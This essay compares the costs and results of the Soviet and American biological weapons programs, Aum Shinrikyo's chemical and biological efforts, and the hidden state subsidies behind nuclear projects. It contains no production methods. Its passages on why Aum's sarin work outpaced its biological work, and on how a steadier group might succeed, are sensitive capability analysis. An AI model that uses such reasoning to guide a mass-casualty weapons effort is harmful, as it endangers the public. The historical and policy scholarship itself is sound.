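The Soviet army started its program in 1928. By the late 1960s it was making so little progress that the military command considered closing it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist who later worked on its successor. Ambitious biologists helped to rescue it, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West, and the biologists wanted money to catch up.

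Their most effective spokesman was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Soviet leadership. He warned that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons. He supposedly said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had won the leaders over. Several said he had no personal interest in weapons. If they were right, part of the weapons budget was a way to pay for ordinary biology.

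The Soviet government decided on a much larger program between 1969 and 1971, then signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons. The Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate took charge. It had its own institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation, ran a much larger network of laboratories and factories. The Agriculture Ministry worked on weapons against crops and livestock. The Health Ministry, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB had smaller roles.

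According to *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006), the 15th Directorate gave the civilian ministries their weapons tasks. Most of the ministries' scientists and technicians did not know what the work was for. This arrangement would make the program's cost hard to estimate even if the archives were open. The Defence Ministry's accounts would probably leave out much of what the civilian ministries spent, and those ministries' budgets also paid for medicines, vaccines and farm research.

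### 32,000, 40,000 or 70,000 people?

Most of the staffing figures originate with Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy director for four years and moved to the United States in 1992. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) told Congress he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. He said Biopreparat made up over half of a program that employed more than 60,000 people.

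*Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker, gives higher numbers. *Building a Forward Line of Defense*, by Luongo, Averre and colleagues, gives a similar breakdown but a lower total.

| Part of the program | Alibek | Tucker | Luongo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 32,000 | 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers | 40,000 |
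| Defence Ministry | – | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Agriculture Ministry | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Other bodies | – | Hundreds in the Academy of Sciences, more elsewhere | – |
| Total | Over 60,000 | About 70,000 | 60,000 to 65,000 |

Tucker's three main parts add up to 65,000, so his total could include up to 5,000 more people in the Health Ministry, the KGB and other bodies. The Biopreparat figures of 32,000 and 40,000 may also differ because of scope. Alibek's figures and those of Luongo and colleagues, who count 50 facilities, both work out to 800 people per facility. With numbers this round the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the higher figure includes about ten more sites. Or the two figures may refer to different years, since Biopreparat's funding began to fall after 1987.

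The estimates of 60,000 to 70,000 total staff agree, but they may not be independent. Tucker credits his total to Alibek. Luongo and colleagues attribute the 65,000 figure to an unnamed government official, but they cite Tucker's interview with Alibek in their account of the military institutes. The military figure is probably the least reliable, because nobody from that part of the program has spoken about it truthfully. Zilinskas calls the military part the larger and more important one, yet by these counts it employed less than a quarter of the staff.

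The head count also greatly overstates the number of weapons experts. Only 30 of the 4,200 staff at Vektor, one of Biopreparat's main institutes, had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Estimates of the number of Soviet scientists with skills relevant to biological weapons range from 5,000 to 10,000, but Alibek thought only about 100 people could make a weapon from start to finish.

### How reliable is Alibek?

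Other evidence supports Alibek's basic account. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, had already revealed the program after defecting to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to cover it up.

He is less reliable on matters outside his own job. He told Congress that a Soviet biological attack very likely caused an outbreak of disease among German troops in 1942, eight years before he was born. Other specialists reject this. He later described long-range missiles with biological warheads, which he had not mentioned when American officials first questioned him. American intelligence does not believe they existed. The cover of his memoir, Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999), calls him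 "the man who ran it", but he was the second-ranking official in one branch of the program.

Alibek also made a living from his expertise. When he testified in 1998, he was a program manager at Battelle, a research contractor. CounterVortex's *Biopreparat* describes him as a resident media expert on bioterrorism and president of AFG Biosolutions, a company whose projects included cancer treatments. This work gave him good reason to make the threat sound large. But his figure for Biopreparat's staff is the lowest of the three, so there is little sign that he inflated it. His account of Biopreparat's size is reasonable to trust, but his claims about the military side call for more caution.

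### Is $35 billion believable?

No surviving budget can confirm the $35 billion because Russia still keeps the program's records secret, so the best available evidence is the program's staff and buildings. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade on the standard history of the program, and much of their book describes the institutes and their workforces, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

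A rough wage bill gives some idea of the program's scale. If the program grew steadily from very few people in 1972 to 65,000 in 1992, it would have used about 650,000 person-years of work. Late Soviet pay is hard to express in dollars, so the table uses what Russian scientists earned afterwards. Tucker reports that high-level scientists were supposed to earn about $100 a month in the late 1990s, and Finlay, writing about 2006, says senior scientists earned about $200. Tucker also cites reports that Iran offered former weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month.

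| Assumed pay | Per person per year, 2025 dollars | 650,000 years of work, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $100 a month, late 1990s | $2,400 | $1.5 billion |
| $200 a month, about 2006 | $3,800 | $2.5 billion |
| Ten times the first figure | $24,000 | $15 billion |
| $5,000 a month, Iran's top offer | $119,000 | $77 billion |

The first two rows are probably too low for the Soviet period, when the state looked after its weapons scientists better than after the economy collapsed. But both rows apply a senior scientist's pay to everyone, including cleaners and guards. Even at ten times the lowest wage, the staff would have cost only a third of the lowest version of the $35 billion estimate.

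The program also paid for buildings, equipment and supplies, which could have cost more than the staff, especially since it built large factories. But they would have to have cost about twenty times as much as the staff for the total to reach $48 billion at the second row's wages. The $35 billion is therefore easier to believe as a guess at what a similar program would have cost at Western prices, which is how the CIA estimated Soviet defence spending in dollars. The program probably cost the Soviet government the equivalent of several billion dollars, perhaps ten or twenty billion, and nobody outside Russia can be much more precise.

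### Where does the American $700 million come from?

*Barriers to Bioweapons* gives a total of $700 million for the American program, presumably based on the approximate budget figures in its appendix. That averages about $26 million a year over 27 years. Other published figures vary so widely that some must be wrong or cover something else.

| Period | What the figure covers | Then-year dollars | 2025 dollars | Does it fit a total of $700 million? |
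|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 to March 1945 | Facilities and equipment | Over $40 million | Over $730 million | Yes |
| 1943–45 | Mostly research and development | $400 million | $7.3 billion | No |
| Fiscal year 1966 | Annual budget | $38 million | $380 million | Yes |
| 1969 | Annual budget | $300 million | $2.6 billion | No |

The first row comes from NTI's *United States Biological Overview* and the rest from Wikipedia's *United States biological weapons program*. The $400 million figure for the wartime program may be the $40 million figure with an extra zero, although the two supposedly cover different things. If the wartime program had cost $400 million, only $300 million would remain for the next 24 years, or $12.5 million a year, a third of the 1966 budget. The program would also have spent $100,000 for each of its roughly 4,000 wartime staff, while the Manhattan Project spent about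 $15,000 for each worker at its peak.

The $300 million for 1969 is almost eight times the budget of three years earlier. At that rate the program would have used up the $700 million in 28 months. The 1969 figure might cover both chemical and biological warfare, including defence against them. The offensive research budget was much smaller. *Evolution of Biological Warfare Policy, 1945-1990* records that in 1969 a Senate committee voted to cut all $16 million (about $140 million in 2025 dollars) that the Pentagon wanted for offensive chemical and biological research.

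The American program began with secret research at 28 universities. The Army then built its main laboratory at Camp Detrick in Maryland and planned a factory near Terre Haute, Indiana. Work slowed after World War II. The Army's official history, *US Army Activity in the U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (1977), treats 1946 to 1949 as years of research and planning and dates the next expansion to the Korean War. In that expansion, the Army enlarged Detrick and built a large production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

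### Why did Nixon end it?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defence. He gave the weapons' unreliability as one reason, according to an archived version of the Wikipedia article *United States biological weapons program*. His government had just reviewed the program for the first time since 1954, although it had been growing since 1961.

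Congress was also pressing him. After press reports on the dangers of storing, moving and testing chemical weapons, members held hearings and threatened large cuts. The program's purpose had also become hard to defend. The National Academies' *Toxicologic Assessment of the Army's Zinc Cadmium Sulfide Dispersion Tests* (1997) explains that American policy was to deter other countries from using biological weapons, and the United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads that could do that.

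Saving money can hardly have been the main reason for ending the program, since it was such a small part of the defence budget. The government had destroyed the whole stockpile by 1973, and it turned laboratories at Detrick over to cancer research.

Soviet officials toured Detrick in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing biological weapons in secret. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this false belief may have led to the huge expansion of one part of the Soviet program. American intelligence may have contributed to the mistake, because until 1971 it fed the Soviets false information that the United States was keeping a secret program. No Soviet document or witness has shown that this affected the decision to expand,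 and Ovchinnikov's lobbying would be enough to explain it.

### Production, testing, defence and duplication

Neither budget can be divided reliably among these activities, but the Soviet sites suggest that large-scale production was expensive. Tucker lists six standby plants that were meant to begin making weapons only if war approached. The government still had to build, staff and maintain them. After an accident at the military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, the Soviet Union closed the plant and moved its work to Kazakhstan, so it paid for the same capacity twice.

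Testing probably took a smaller share. From the 1950s the Soviet Union did all of its open-air testing at one island site in the Aral Sea. The United States ran large trials over the Pacific in the 1960s. These needed ships and aircraft, whose costs may have appeared in other military budgets.

Defence is the hardest part to separate, because Soviet institutes often did offensive and defensive work side by side. Scientists at Kirov developed a vaccine that helped cut one disease's recorded livestock deaths from 30,500 in 1947 to 3,500 in 1960. Strict accounting would exclude that work from the cost of the weapons program, but the same people were also working on weapons in the same buildings. American spending on biological defence alone grew in the 1980s until, adjusted for inflation, it exceeded the offensive program's annual cost in most of the years that program ran.

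The Soviet program also duplicated work. The Defence Ministry had little enthusiasm for genetic engineering and partly continued with its older methods while Biopreparat pursued the new ones. But according to Zilinskas, the Health Ministry's institutes shared some results with Biopreparat and the military, which then did not have to repeat the studies.

### How do these costs compare with nuclear weapons?

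In 2025 dollars, the American biological program cost about a fifth to a quarter as much over its 27 years as the Manhattan Project. It cost around 1 percent of what the United States spent on developing, testing and building nuclear warheads up to 1996. The Soviet biological program at its peak employed about a ninth as many people as the Soviet atomic project in 1951, or about a fifth as many excluding the atomic project's miners and prospectors.

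So biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones for both countries, as the Office of Technology Assessment expected, but they cost far more than the under $10 million it projected for a large arsenal. The American program cost $3 billion to $4 billion in the same 1993 dollars, at least 300 times as much. Most of the difference is because the American figure also covers decades of research, testing, defence and reorganisation. Iraq's biological program falls between the two, at over $80 million for its last five years according to *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

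### What did the money buy?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks both countries got poor value. By her account, the American program produced a small arsenal of bombs and half a dozen agents to fill them, but no missiles to carry them. The Soviet program armed bombs with several traditional agents. Its main aim in its last two decades was to develop genetically engineered agents, but that work never got beyond the exploratory stage.

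The introduction to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly discussion of her book, summarises her reasons. The American program had low priority, no unified management and too many reorganisations. In the Soviet Union, central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy encouraged scientists to follow approved procedures and sometimes to fake results. These are mostly failures of organisation, and a bigger budget would not obviously have fixed them.

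Others rate the Soviet achievement more highly. Eden and colleagues point out that the Soviet program, though inefficient, made hundreds of tons of weapons material. Alibek called it the most sophisticated program in the world by far. Zilinskas lists nine agents for the period before 1972 and 15 for the period after, although half of the eight additions were livestock diseases. Some accounts say that a few of the new engineered agents had passed their tests by 1990. Even so, everything the Soviet Union stockpiled came from older work, so the expensive new research of the 1970s and 1980s added nothing to the stockpile.

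The Soviet Union may have produced a greater weight of material per dollar than the United States did. Comparing the weapons' military usefulness is much harder, because neither country used them in a major war. After signing the 1972 treaty, the Soviet Union had to keep its weapons secret, so it could not use them to deter an enemy. They would have been useful only in an actual war, and none of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had clearance to know how the military planned to use them. Many guessed that the target was China.

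## What did Aum Shinrikyo spend, and what did it get?

The Soviet and American biological programs employed thousands of people. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological and chemical weapons with its followers' money and at most a few hundred staff.

Aum Shinrikyo's founder, Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and soon began to preach that the world was about to end. In 1990 he and his followers ran for parliament. After they lost badly, he set out to bring on the catastrophe himself. The fullest account of what followed is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the second edition of a study for a Washington think tank. Danzig and his colleagues interviewed several of the cult's former leaders, some of them on death row.

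### Where the money came from

Aum's full-time members gave it everything they owned. There were 390 of them at the end of 1989, and Asahara later claimed 1,700. Ordinary members paid for training and rituals. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, lists prices such as $10,000 a month (about $21,000 in 2025 dollars) for a headset that supposedly matched the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's, and $20 (about $42) for a small bottle of his bath water.

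The cult also ran noodle restaurants, a tea plantation in Sri Lanka and a chain of computer shops. It apparently collected $9.2 million (roughly $20 million) from one community in return for leaving. Japanese officials concluded that it had made and sold illegal drugs, but nobody has published a figure for that income.

### Was it worth a billion dollars?

The usual figure for Aum's wealth is $1 billion (about $2.1 billion in 2025 dollars). The Senate report attributes this figure to Japanese government estimates of over 100 billion yen. One cult leader put Aum's net worth at about $1.5 billion (about $3.2 billion) in March 1995. Estimates of around $300 million (about $630 million) also circulate, but their origin is unclear. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, says only that followers had donated hundreds of millions of dollars.

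The $1.5 billion figure is the easiest to doubt, because a cult leader had a strong incentive to make the organisation look successful. The exchange rate explains a little of the gap, since the yen was unusually strong that spring and 100 billion yen was worth about $1.1 billion.

Much of the $1 billion was probably property. Japanese officials listed 16 sites in 11 prefectures, along with a helicopter, boats, gold and cash. Police reportedly found 700 million yen (then about $7 million) and ten kilograms of gold in one building, together less than 1 percent of the total. Land prices had been falling since the early 1990s, so a valuation based on earlier prices would have been too high. The cult also could not have sold the land under its compounds without giving them up.

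The size of the membership is another check on the $1 billion figure. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts it at about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, so $1 billion would be $100,000 each. Some members gave the cult houses in Tokyo, but many were in their twenties and thirties and can't have owned much. Aum had even more followers in Russia, but they were mostly students and probably had less to give.

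The computer business could account for some of the rest. Japanese press reports said Aum had paid foreign companies over $400 million in three years (about $870 million in 2025 dollars), of which about $300 million went to a Taiwanese supplier of computers and parts. These payments are evidence of a large turnover but only weak evidence about profit, since the cult was buying stock to resell.

Aum was certainly not that rich in 1990. Its election campaign cost about $7 million (about $17 million), which Danzig and colleagues describe as a serious but brief threat to its finances. One of its leaders also ran off with $1.5 million (about $3.7 million). If losses of that size could endanger the cult, either it acquired most of its fortune in the next five years or it could not easily turn its assets into cash. A fortune of several hundred million dollars, much of it in land, is more plausible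 than a billion dollars that Asahara could have spent on weapons.

### What did the weapons cost?

Aum's known spending on weapons of mass destruction was far smaller than its wealth, which is sometimes quoted as if it were a weapons budget. Most of the known spending went on one building.

| Item | Then-year dollars | 2025 dollars | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin plant and its contents | $30 million | $66 million | The UN, as cited by Danzig and colleagues |
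| Sarin plant, lower figure | $10 million | $22 million | No first source found |
| Whole chemical program | – | – | No sourced total found |
| Whole biological program | – | – | No sourced total found |
| Land and mining leases in Australia, 1993 | $440,000 | $1 million | Senate staff, largely from Australian police documents |
| Nuclear weapon from Russia | $15 million | $33 million | Unclear, and no sign that anyone paid it |

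Aum built the plant at its main compound near Mount Fuji to make sarin, a nerve agent, in bulk. Crime Library's *False Prophet* gives no source for its $10 million figure. That figure might cover only the building, while the UN figure also covers the contents, but this is a guess. The UN figure is the better one to use because its source is named. It is about 3 percent of Aum's fortune if the group had $1 billion, or 10 percent if it had $300 million.

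Neither figure seems to include labour. About 100 members built and ran the plant, and the cult's science ministry, which did much of the weapons work, reportedly had over 300 people. Full-time members had given up paid work, so they cost the cult little more than food and lodging. If Aum had paid the plant's workers $40,000 a year each, wages would have been about $4 million a year (about $9 million in 2025 dollars).

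The chemical program's total cost would also include laboratories, raw materials and vehicles. The plant was probably the largest item, so a total of several tens of millions of dollars seems reasonable. That is close to the Office of Technology Assessment's projection for hundreds of tons of chemical agent, though Asahara planned to make only 70 tons.

The biological program was probably cheaper than the chemical one. Bleek says the cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but he does not divide the sum between the two programs. Aum built much of its own equipment, partly for secrecy and partly because its leaders thought this would be quicker and cheaper. By 1995 it was putting up a four-storey building for biological work, which may have cost more than everything the program had used until then.

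### The $15 million bomb

Kiyohide Hayakawa, who bought land and arms for the cult, visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995. Police later seized notes in which he had written "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and listed several prices. The Senate subcommittee's staff could not tell whether the notes recorded real negotiations.

Accounts differ on what the $15 million was. Some describe it as the budget for Hayakawa's trips in 1994, while Wikipedia's *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction* calls it the lowest of several offers he received. Both versions may come from his notes, but the Senate report doesn't reproduce the prices, so it can't be used to check which is right. Nobody has shown that Aum paid any money or that a seller had a weapon to deliver, so the figure is poor evidence of what a stolen warhead would cost.

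Aum's spending in Australia is better documented. In 1993 it bought a remote sheep farm for about $400,000, plus eight mining leases at about $4,700 each, hoping to find uranium. It sold the farm about a year later.

Claims about the cult's payments for influence in Russia are even harder to use. The alleged payments involving one senior official range from 10 million yen to $100 million (roughly $200,000 to $220 million in 2025 dollars). He admitted meeting the cult's leaders but denied helping them.

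### What did it get?

| Program | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, 1990–95 | Dozens of releases, and attempts on individuals | None known |
| Chemical: Matsumoto, June 1994 | One, aimed at judges in a case against the cult | 8 |
| Chemical: Tokyo subway, March 1995 | One, on five trains | 13 |
| Chemical: attacks on individuals, 1993–95 | Several | 1 |
| Nuclear | None | None |

The number of biological attacks depends on what counts as an attack. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and one of the study's main witnesses, told Danzig's team that the cult had released material 20 to 40 times in 1990 alone. He said this could be called 20 to 40 attacks, one series of attacks, or no attack at all, because the material was harmless. Nobody outside the cult realised at the time that there had been an attack.

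The death tolls have risen since the first reports, which gave seven for Matsumoto and 12 for Tokyo. The figure of more than 6,000 injured in Tokyo mostly counts people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred were seriously hurt. Some of those survivors still had memory and movement problems seven years later.

The large plant contributed nothing to these attacks. Japan's Ministry of Justice describes it as nearly completed, and in 1995 the Senate staff believed that it had produced the sarin used at Matsumoto. Danzig's team at first thought that it had produced a little, but after further interviews they concluded that all of the cult's sarin had come from laboratories and none from the plant. The plant had accidents and leaks, and the cult shut it down at the end of 1994. A few weeks later, fearing a police search, members used a statue of the Buddha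 to disguise the plant's purpose.

The most expensive item in Aum's known weapons spending killed nobody. Dividing the program's cost by the number of deaths would be meaningless, because the work that led to the deaths used only a small and unknown part of the money.

### Why did the chemical program do better?

Two men ran Aum's technical work, according to Danzig and colleagues. Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, had a master's degree in chemistry and was good at learning from published research. Seiichi Endo ran the biological program, which used bacteria, but he had studied viruses and left university before finishing his training.

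They think this was more than bad luck, because a trained chemist can learn much of what he needs from books, while biological work depends more on tacit knowledge. Danzig told Global Security Newswire, in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Chemists could also find out fairly quickly whether their work had succeeded. The cult's leaders never knew what was wrong with the biological weapons, so Endo could blame the spraying equipment while others blamed the bacteria.

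Aum attracted graduates in physics, medicine, chemistry and genetics from some of Japan's best universities, but its leaders gave the weapons work to people they trusted and hoped that these people would have the right skills. Aum could not advertise for an experienced microbiologist, as a company or a government could have done, without revealing its plans. It tried and failed to hire a Russian engineer with experience of making sarin to fix the plant.

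Secrecy also made it hard to get a second opinion. A dozen or so leaders did most of the important work themselves, including the attacks, while running a fast-growing religion. In 1990 a land dispute led to the arrest of three of them, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it feared a search. The biological work did not resume until 1992.

Asahara's absolute authority made it easy to start and fund programs, but it put the wrong people in charge of technical decisions. Endo owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and fundraising success, so he kept his program despite repeated failures. Tsuchiya, who ranked lower, said his superiors had used their rank to make him use a worse method. They also kept interrupting him with other projects, including illegal drugs. Hideo Murai, the science minister, ignored an engineer's warning that a vehicle built for an attack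 would catch fire, and it caught fire during the attack.

Secrecy and bad leadership affected both the chemical and the biological program, so they cannot explain much of the difference between the two. These factors better explain why both programs did worse than the cult's money and education would suggest. The difference more likely came from skill and from how much each field depends on practice. Iraq's experience partly fits this explanation, since Iraq also got much more military use from its chemical weapons than from its biological ones.

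The evidence about skill is one-sided, however. Endo refused to be interviewed, so the poor opinion of his abilities comes partly from colleagues, including Tsuchiya, who had competed with him for Asahara's favour. Tsuchiya also said that Nakagawa and the engineer in charge of the plant knew nothing about chemistry, and Nakagawa thought that Tsuchiya's knowledge was limited. Nakagawa blamed the plant's failure on leaders who could not manage a large project. With only one chemist and one biologist to compare, nobody can say how much the result depended on the two men.

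### Could a less erratic group have done better?

Bleek thinks that Aum's failure with biological weapons owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and that later groups may be less inept. He worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, so his opinion is not entirely independent of it. He also argues that the cult faced so many obstacles that overcoming just one of them would probably not have been enough.

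The argument is stronger for chemical weapons. The summary of the study's first edition, reprinted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011), called the chemical program "even more capable than would have been evident" from the Tokyo attack. The leaders planned that attack in two days because they expected a police raid, and the sarin was poor quality. Experts told the Senate subcommittee's staff that a better-prepared attack could have killed tens of thousands. Nakagawa believed the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

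CTC Sentinel draws nearly the opposite lesson, that even a rich group with real scientists could not build a true weapon of mass destruction. Both readings go somewhat beyond the evidence. The estimate of tens of thousands of deaths assumes that everything in the attack worked, and something went wrong in almost every attack Aum carried out. Nakagawa's forecast assumes that the police would have left the cult alone for years. But Aum kept trying after each failure, and its second large sarin attack was deadlier than its first. A steadier group with the same money could plausibly have killed many more than 13 people with chemical weapons. We can learn much less from Aum about biological weapons, because it probably never had one that worked.

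A steadier group might also have lacked Aum's advantages. Asahara's followers gave him their savings, worked without pay and kept his secrets because they believed he was a saviour, and for the same reason few of them told him when a plan was foolish. An organisation that welcomed criticism and hired outside specialists would probably have made fewer mistakes, but it would have had to trust many more people not to go to the police.

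## What did states provide that never appeared in the budgets?

States gave their weapons programs cover, meaning the territory, security, secrecy and legal immunity that let a program operate undisturbed. A government could order soldiers to guard its work, while Aum Shinrikyo had to hide its own from the police. States also gave their programs first claim on scarce goods and workers. They recorded this help at a low price or not at all, so their accounts understate what an outsider would have to find for itself.

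### Land, priorities and silver

On 6 October 1942 the American government asked a federal court for the land it wanted at Oak Ridge, and it had legal possession the next day. Owners had to start leaving in mid-November. The government paid $2,585,470 (about $48 million in 2025 dollars) for 55,180 acres, according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the bomb project. That is about 0.2 percent of Oak Ridge's recorded cost. The project also borrowed roughly 1,300 acres for free from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency.

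The price of the land excludes the cost of the appraisers and other staff who acquired it, which went into a general military account that nobody could break down. It also excludes the owners' moving expenses, which the War Department had no money to help with. Asking prices for nearby farms rose sharply as hundreds of households went looking at once. Some of these households had only recently moved to the area, after the Tennessee Valley Authority took their previous land.

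Forcing owners to sell saved surprisingly little money. Owners who went to a jury won 41 percent more than the Army's first appraisals. If every owner had received that much, the land would have cost only about $430,000 more (about $8 million in 2025 dollars). By August 1944 the project was spending more each day than all this land cost, so it would surely have paid extra to avoid a delay. The government's legal power gave it the right to start before anyone had agreed on a price.

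Priority ratings also saved time. Wartime agencies ranked orders for scarce goods, and factories had to fill them by rank. The project's officers could give an order the top rating on their own authority, a power no other program had. They used it for more than $77 million of goods (about $1.4 billion in 2025 dollars). Early in 1943 the project needed $5 million of equipment (about $93 million) from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders already outranked the project's order. Offering more money would not have helped, so the officers raised the rating.

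The Manhattan District (1947) concluded in its volume on priorities that the project "could not have succeeded" without its top priority. An office that assigned priorities may have been inclined to think so, but the General Electric order suggests it was at least partly right. The project also collected about 4,000 used machine tools, many of them from other government programs. It stationed an officer at one aircraft factory on Long Island to stop anyone else from taking the tools that Los Alamos wanted.

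The Treasury lent 14,700 tons of silver to Y-12, one of the uranium enrichment plants, for its magnets because the armed forces needed copper for shells. Inside Science's *Silver Crucial For WWII Bomb* (2010) describes armed guards on the trains that carried the silver. The last bars went back in 1970, with about 0.04 percent missing. A passage in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), apparently from Groves's memoir, gives construction costs that exclude the value of the silver.

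The Manhattan District valued the silver at about $250 million (about $4.6 billion in 2025 dollars), while the Oak Ridge Y-12 Plant's *Our Hidden Past* puts it at $600 million (about $11 billion). The higher figure is close to the silver's value at the official monetary rate of $1.29 an ounce, and the lower one is nearer to its value at wartime market prices.

The Treasury got its silver back, so the subsidy is better measured by the interest on those sums than by the sums themselves. At 2.5 percent, roughly what the government paid on long-term debt during the war, the interest would have been $6 million to $15 million a year (about $115 million to $275 million in 2025 dollars). Three years of interest comes to between 4 and 9 percent of Y-12's recorded cost. A private group could perhaps have paid that, but it would have had trouble finding a lender other than the Treasury with 14,700 tons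 of silver.

### Prisoners and occupied mines

At the end of 1944, only about 500 people worked in the Soviet uranium industry. Medvedev explains in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that the state could not find volunteers for remote mines in Central Asia. That December, Stalin handed uranium mining to the secret police, who could send prisoners and deported minorities to the mines. By 1950, the main Central Asian mining enterprise had 18,000 workers, including 7,210 prisoners.

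Prisoners also built the plants. Medvedev counts 20,376 of them at Chelyabinsk-40, the first plutonium centre, at the end of 1947. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* quotes CIA documents that put the number at about 60,000, without a clear date. The lower figure is more convincing for the late 1940s, because Medvedev puts the entire construction workforce in 1948, including soldiers, at 45,000.

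As with the land at Oak Ridge, prison labor probably saved only a modest amount of money. At the average Soviet wage of about 600 rubles a month, 20,376 workers would have cost around 147 million rubles a year. That is under 3 percent of the yearly investment planned for the atomic industry in 1950–54, and the state still had to feed, house and guard its prisoners. It gained more from being able to send people where they would not have gone for ordinary pay.

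A state could also stop workers from leaving. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017) describes how the Soviet government kept its nuclear cities off maps. Prisoners who had built the weapons laboratory still knew where it was when they finished their sentences, so in December 1948 an order sent 2,000 of them to a special camp in the far east of the country. A private employer cannot exile its former workers, though it can ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

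The Soviet Union got some of its uranium from the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia, which its troops occupied in August 1945. Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* describes a secret treaty that November that made the Soviet Union the only buyer, at the cost of production plus a normal profit. The purchases would look ordinary in an account book, even though the Czechoslovak government could not look for a better offer and 3,563 of the 7,966 people working at Jáchymov in 1948 were German prisoners of war, which probably kept the cost of production down.

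The Soviet Union treated uranium mining in eastern Germany as a form of war reparations, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Historical Development*. Wismut's *Glückauf at shaft 371* explains that the mining company took the name Wismut, German for bismuth, to hide that it was mining uranium. A company health report recorded 1,281 fatal accidents in the second half of 1949. No estimate of the Soviet program's spending accounts for the harm to miners and their families.

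### Civilian fronts

Biopreparat, which worked on Soviet biological weapons, was officially a pharmaceutical organisation, so it had a believable reason to hire microbiologists and build fermentation plants. This cover had government authority behind it. Zilinskas quotes the director of a Moscow institute on three decrees, issued in 1973, 1981 and 1985 while the programme was secret, that assigned the work to five institutes of the Academy of Sciences and several ministries. The director was still using the cover story after the Soviet Union ended, calling the work a biosecurity effort. In the 1930s, the Soviet state had obtained expertise more crudely, when the secret police arrested microbiologists and put them to work in prison laboratories.

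A civilian front makes a weapons program harder to keep secret because it employs civilians. Former Biopreparat staff revealed the program, while its military officers kept its secrets.

Israel had to deceive the United States, an ally, about its nuclear site at Dimona. It let American officials believe that the site was a textile plant, and later a metallurgical laboratory, until Ben-Gurion acknowledged a reactor in December 1960 and said it was for peaceful research. American scientists visited several times during the 1960s, but Israel controlled the visits, and the scientists reported no evidence of weapons work. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, revealed an underground plutonium plant that the scientists had not seen.

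The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that Israel had built a false control room for the visitors and bricked up the lifts to the lower floors. Much of his account rests on unnamed sources, but if it is right, the building work would have cost almost nothing compared with the reactor. The deception worked because the United States could put pressure on Israel but had no legal power to search the site.

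### What protected Aum Shinrikyo?

Aum had no government behind it, but it had legal protection. The Tokyo authorities registered it as a religious corporation in August 1989. That status exempted donations from tax and lowered the tax on its businesses. It also made officials reluctant to interfere, in a country that had adopted strong guarantees of religious freedom after the abuses of its pre-war government. Registration cost Aum very little, and its considerable benefits lasted nearly six years.

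The law let religious groups open premises almost anywhere. Former members told the staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Aum used this right to extort money from towns, threatening to move in unless residents paid. It reportedly took $9.2 million from one community this way.

The police were slow to act even on violent crimes. In November 1989, three months after the registration, Aum members murdered a lawyer who represented the cult's opponents, along with his wife and baby son. The case remained unsolved until members confessed in 1995. In July 1994 the police went to Aum's main compound because of a strange smell nearby, but the cult refused to let them in and they did not pursue the matter. Japanese experts told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that this inaction had persuaded the cult it was invincible.

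Aum's protection weakened in early 1995, when the police planned to search its buildings for a kidnapped notary. Members of the armed forces who had joined the cult warned its leaders, who ordered the subway attack, the cult's deadliest, to disrupt the investigation. A government that threatens a group's protection without removing it quickly may provoke the group into using whatever weapons it has.

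The second effect was that Aum collapsed. Between 23 March and early September the police carried out over 500 raids and arrested 398 followers. The Senate staff linked Aum to several more attacks and attempts in those months, none of them fatal. In October a Tokyo court ordered the religious corporation to dissolve. The authorities had by then seized or frozen only part of Aum's assets, so it still had substantial money, but it could no longer run a weapons program.

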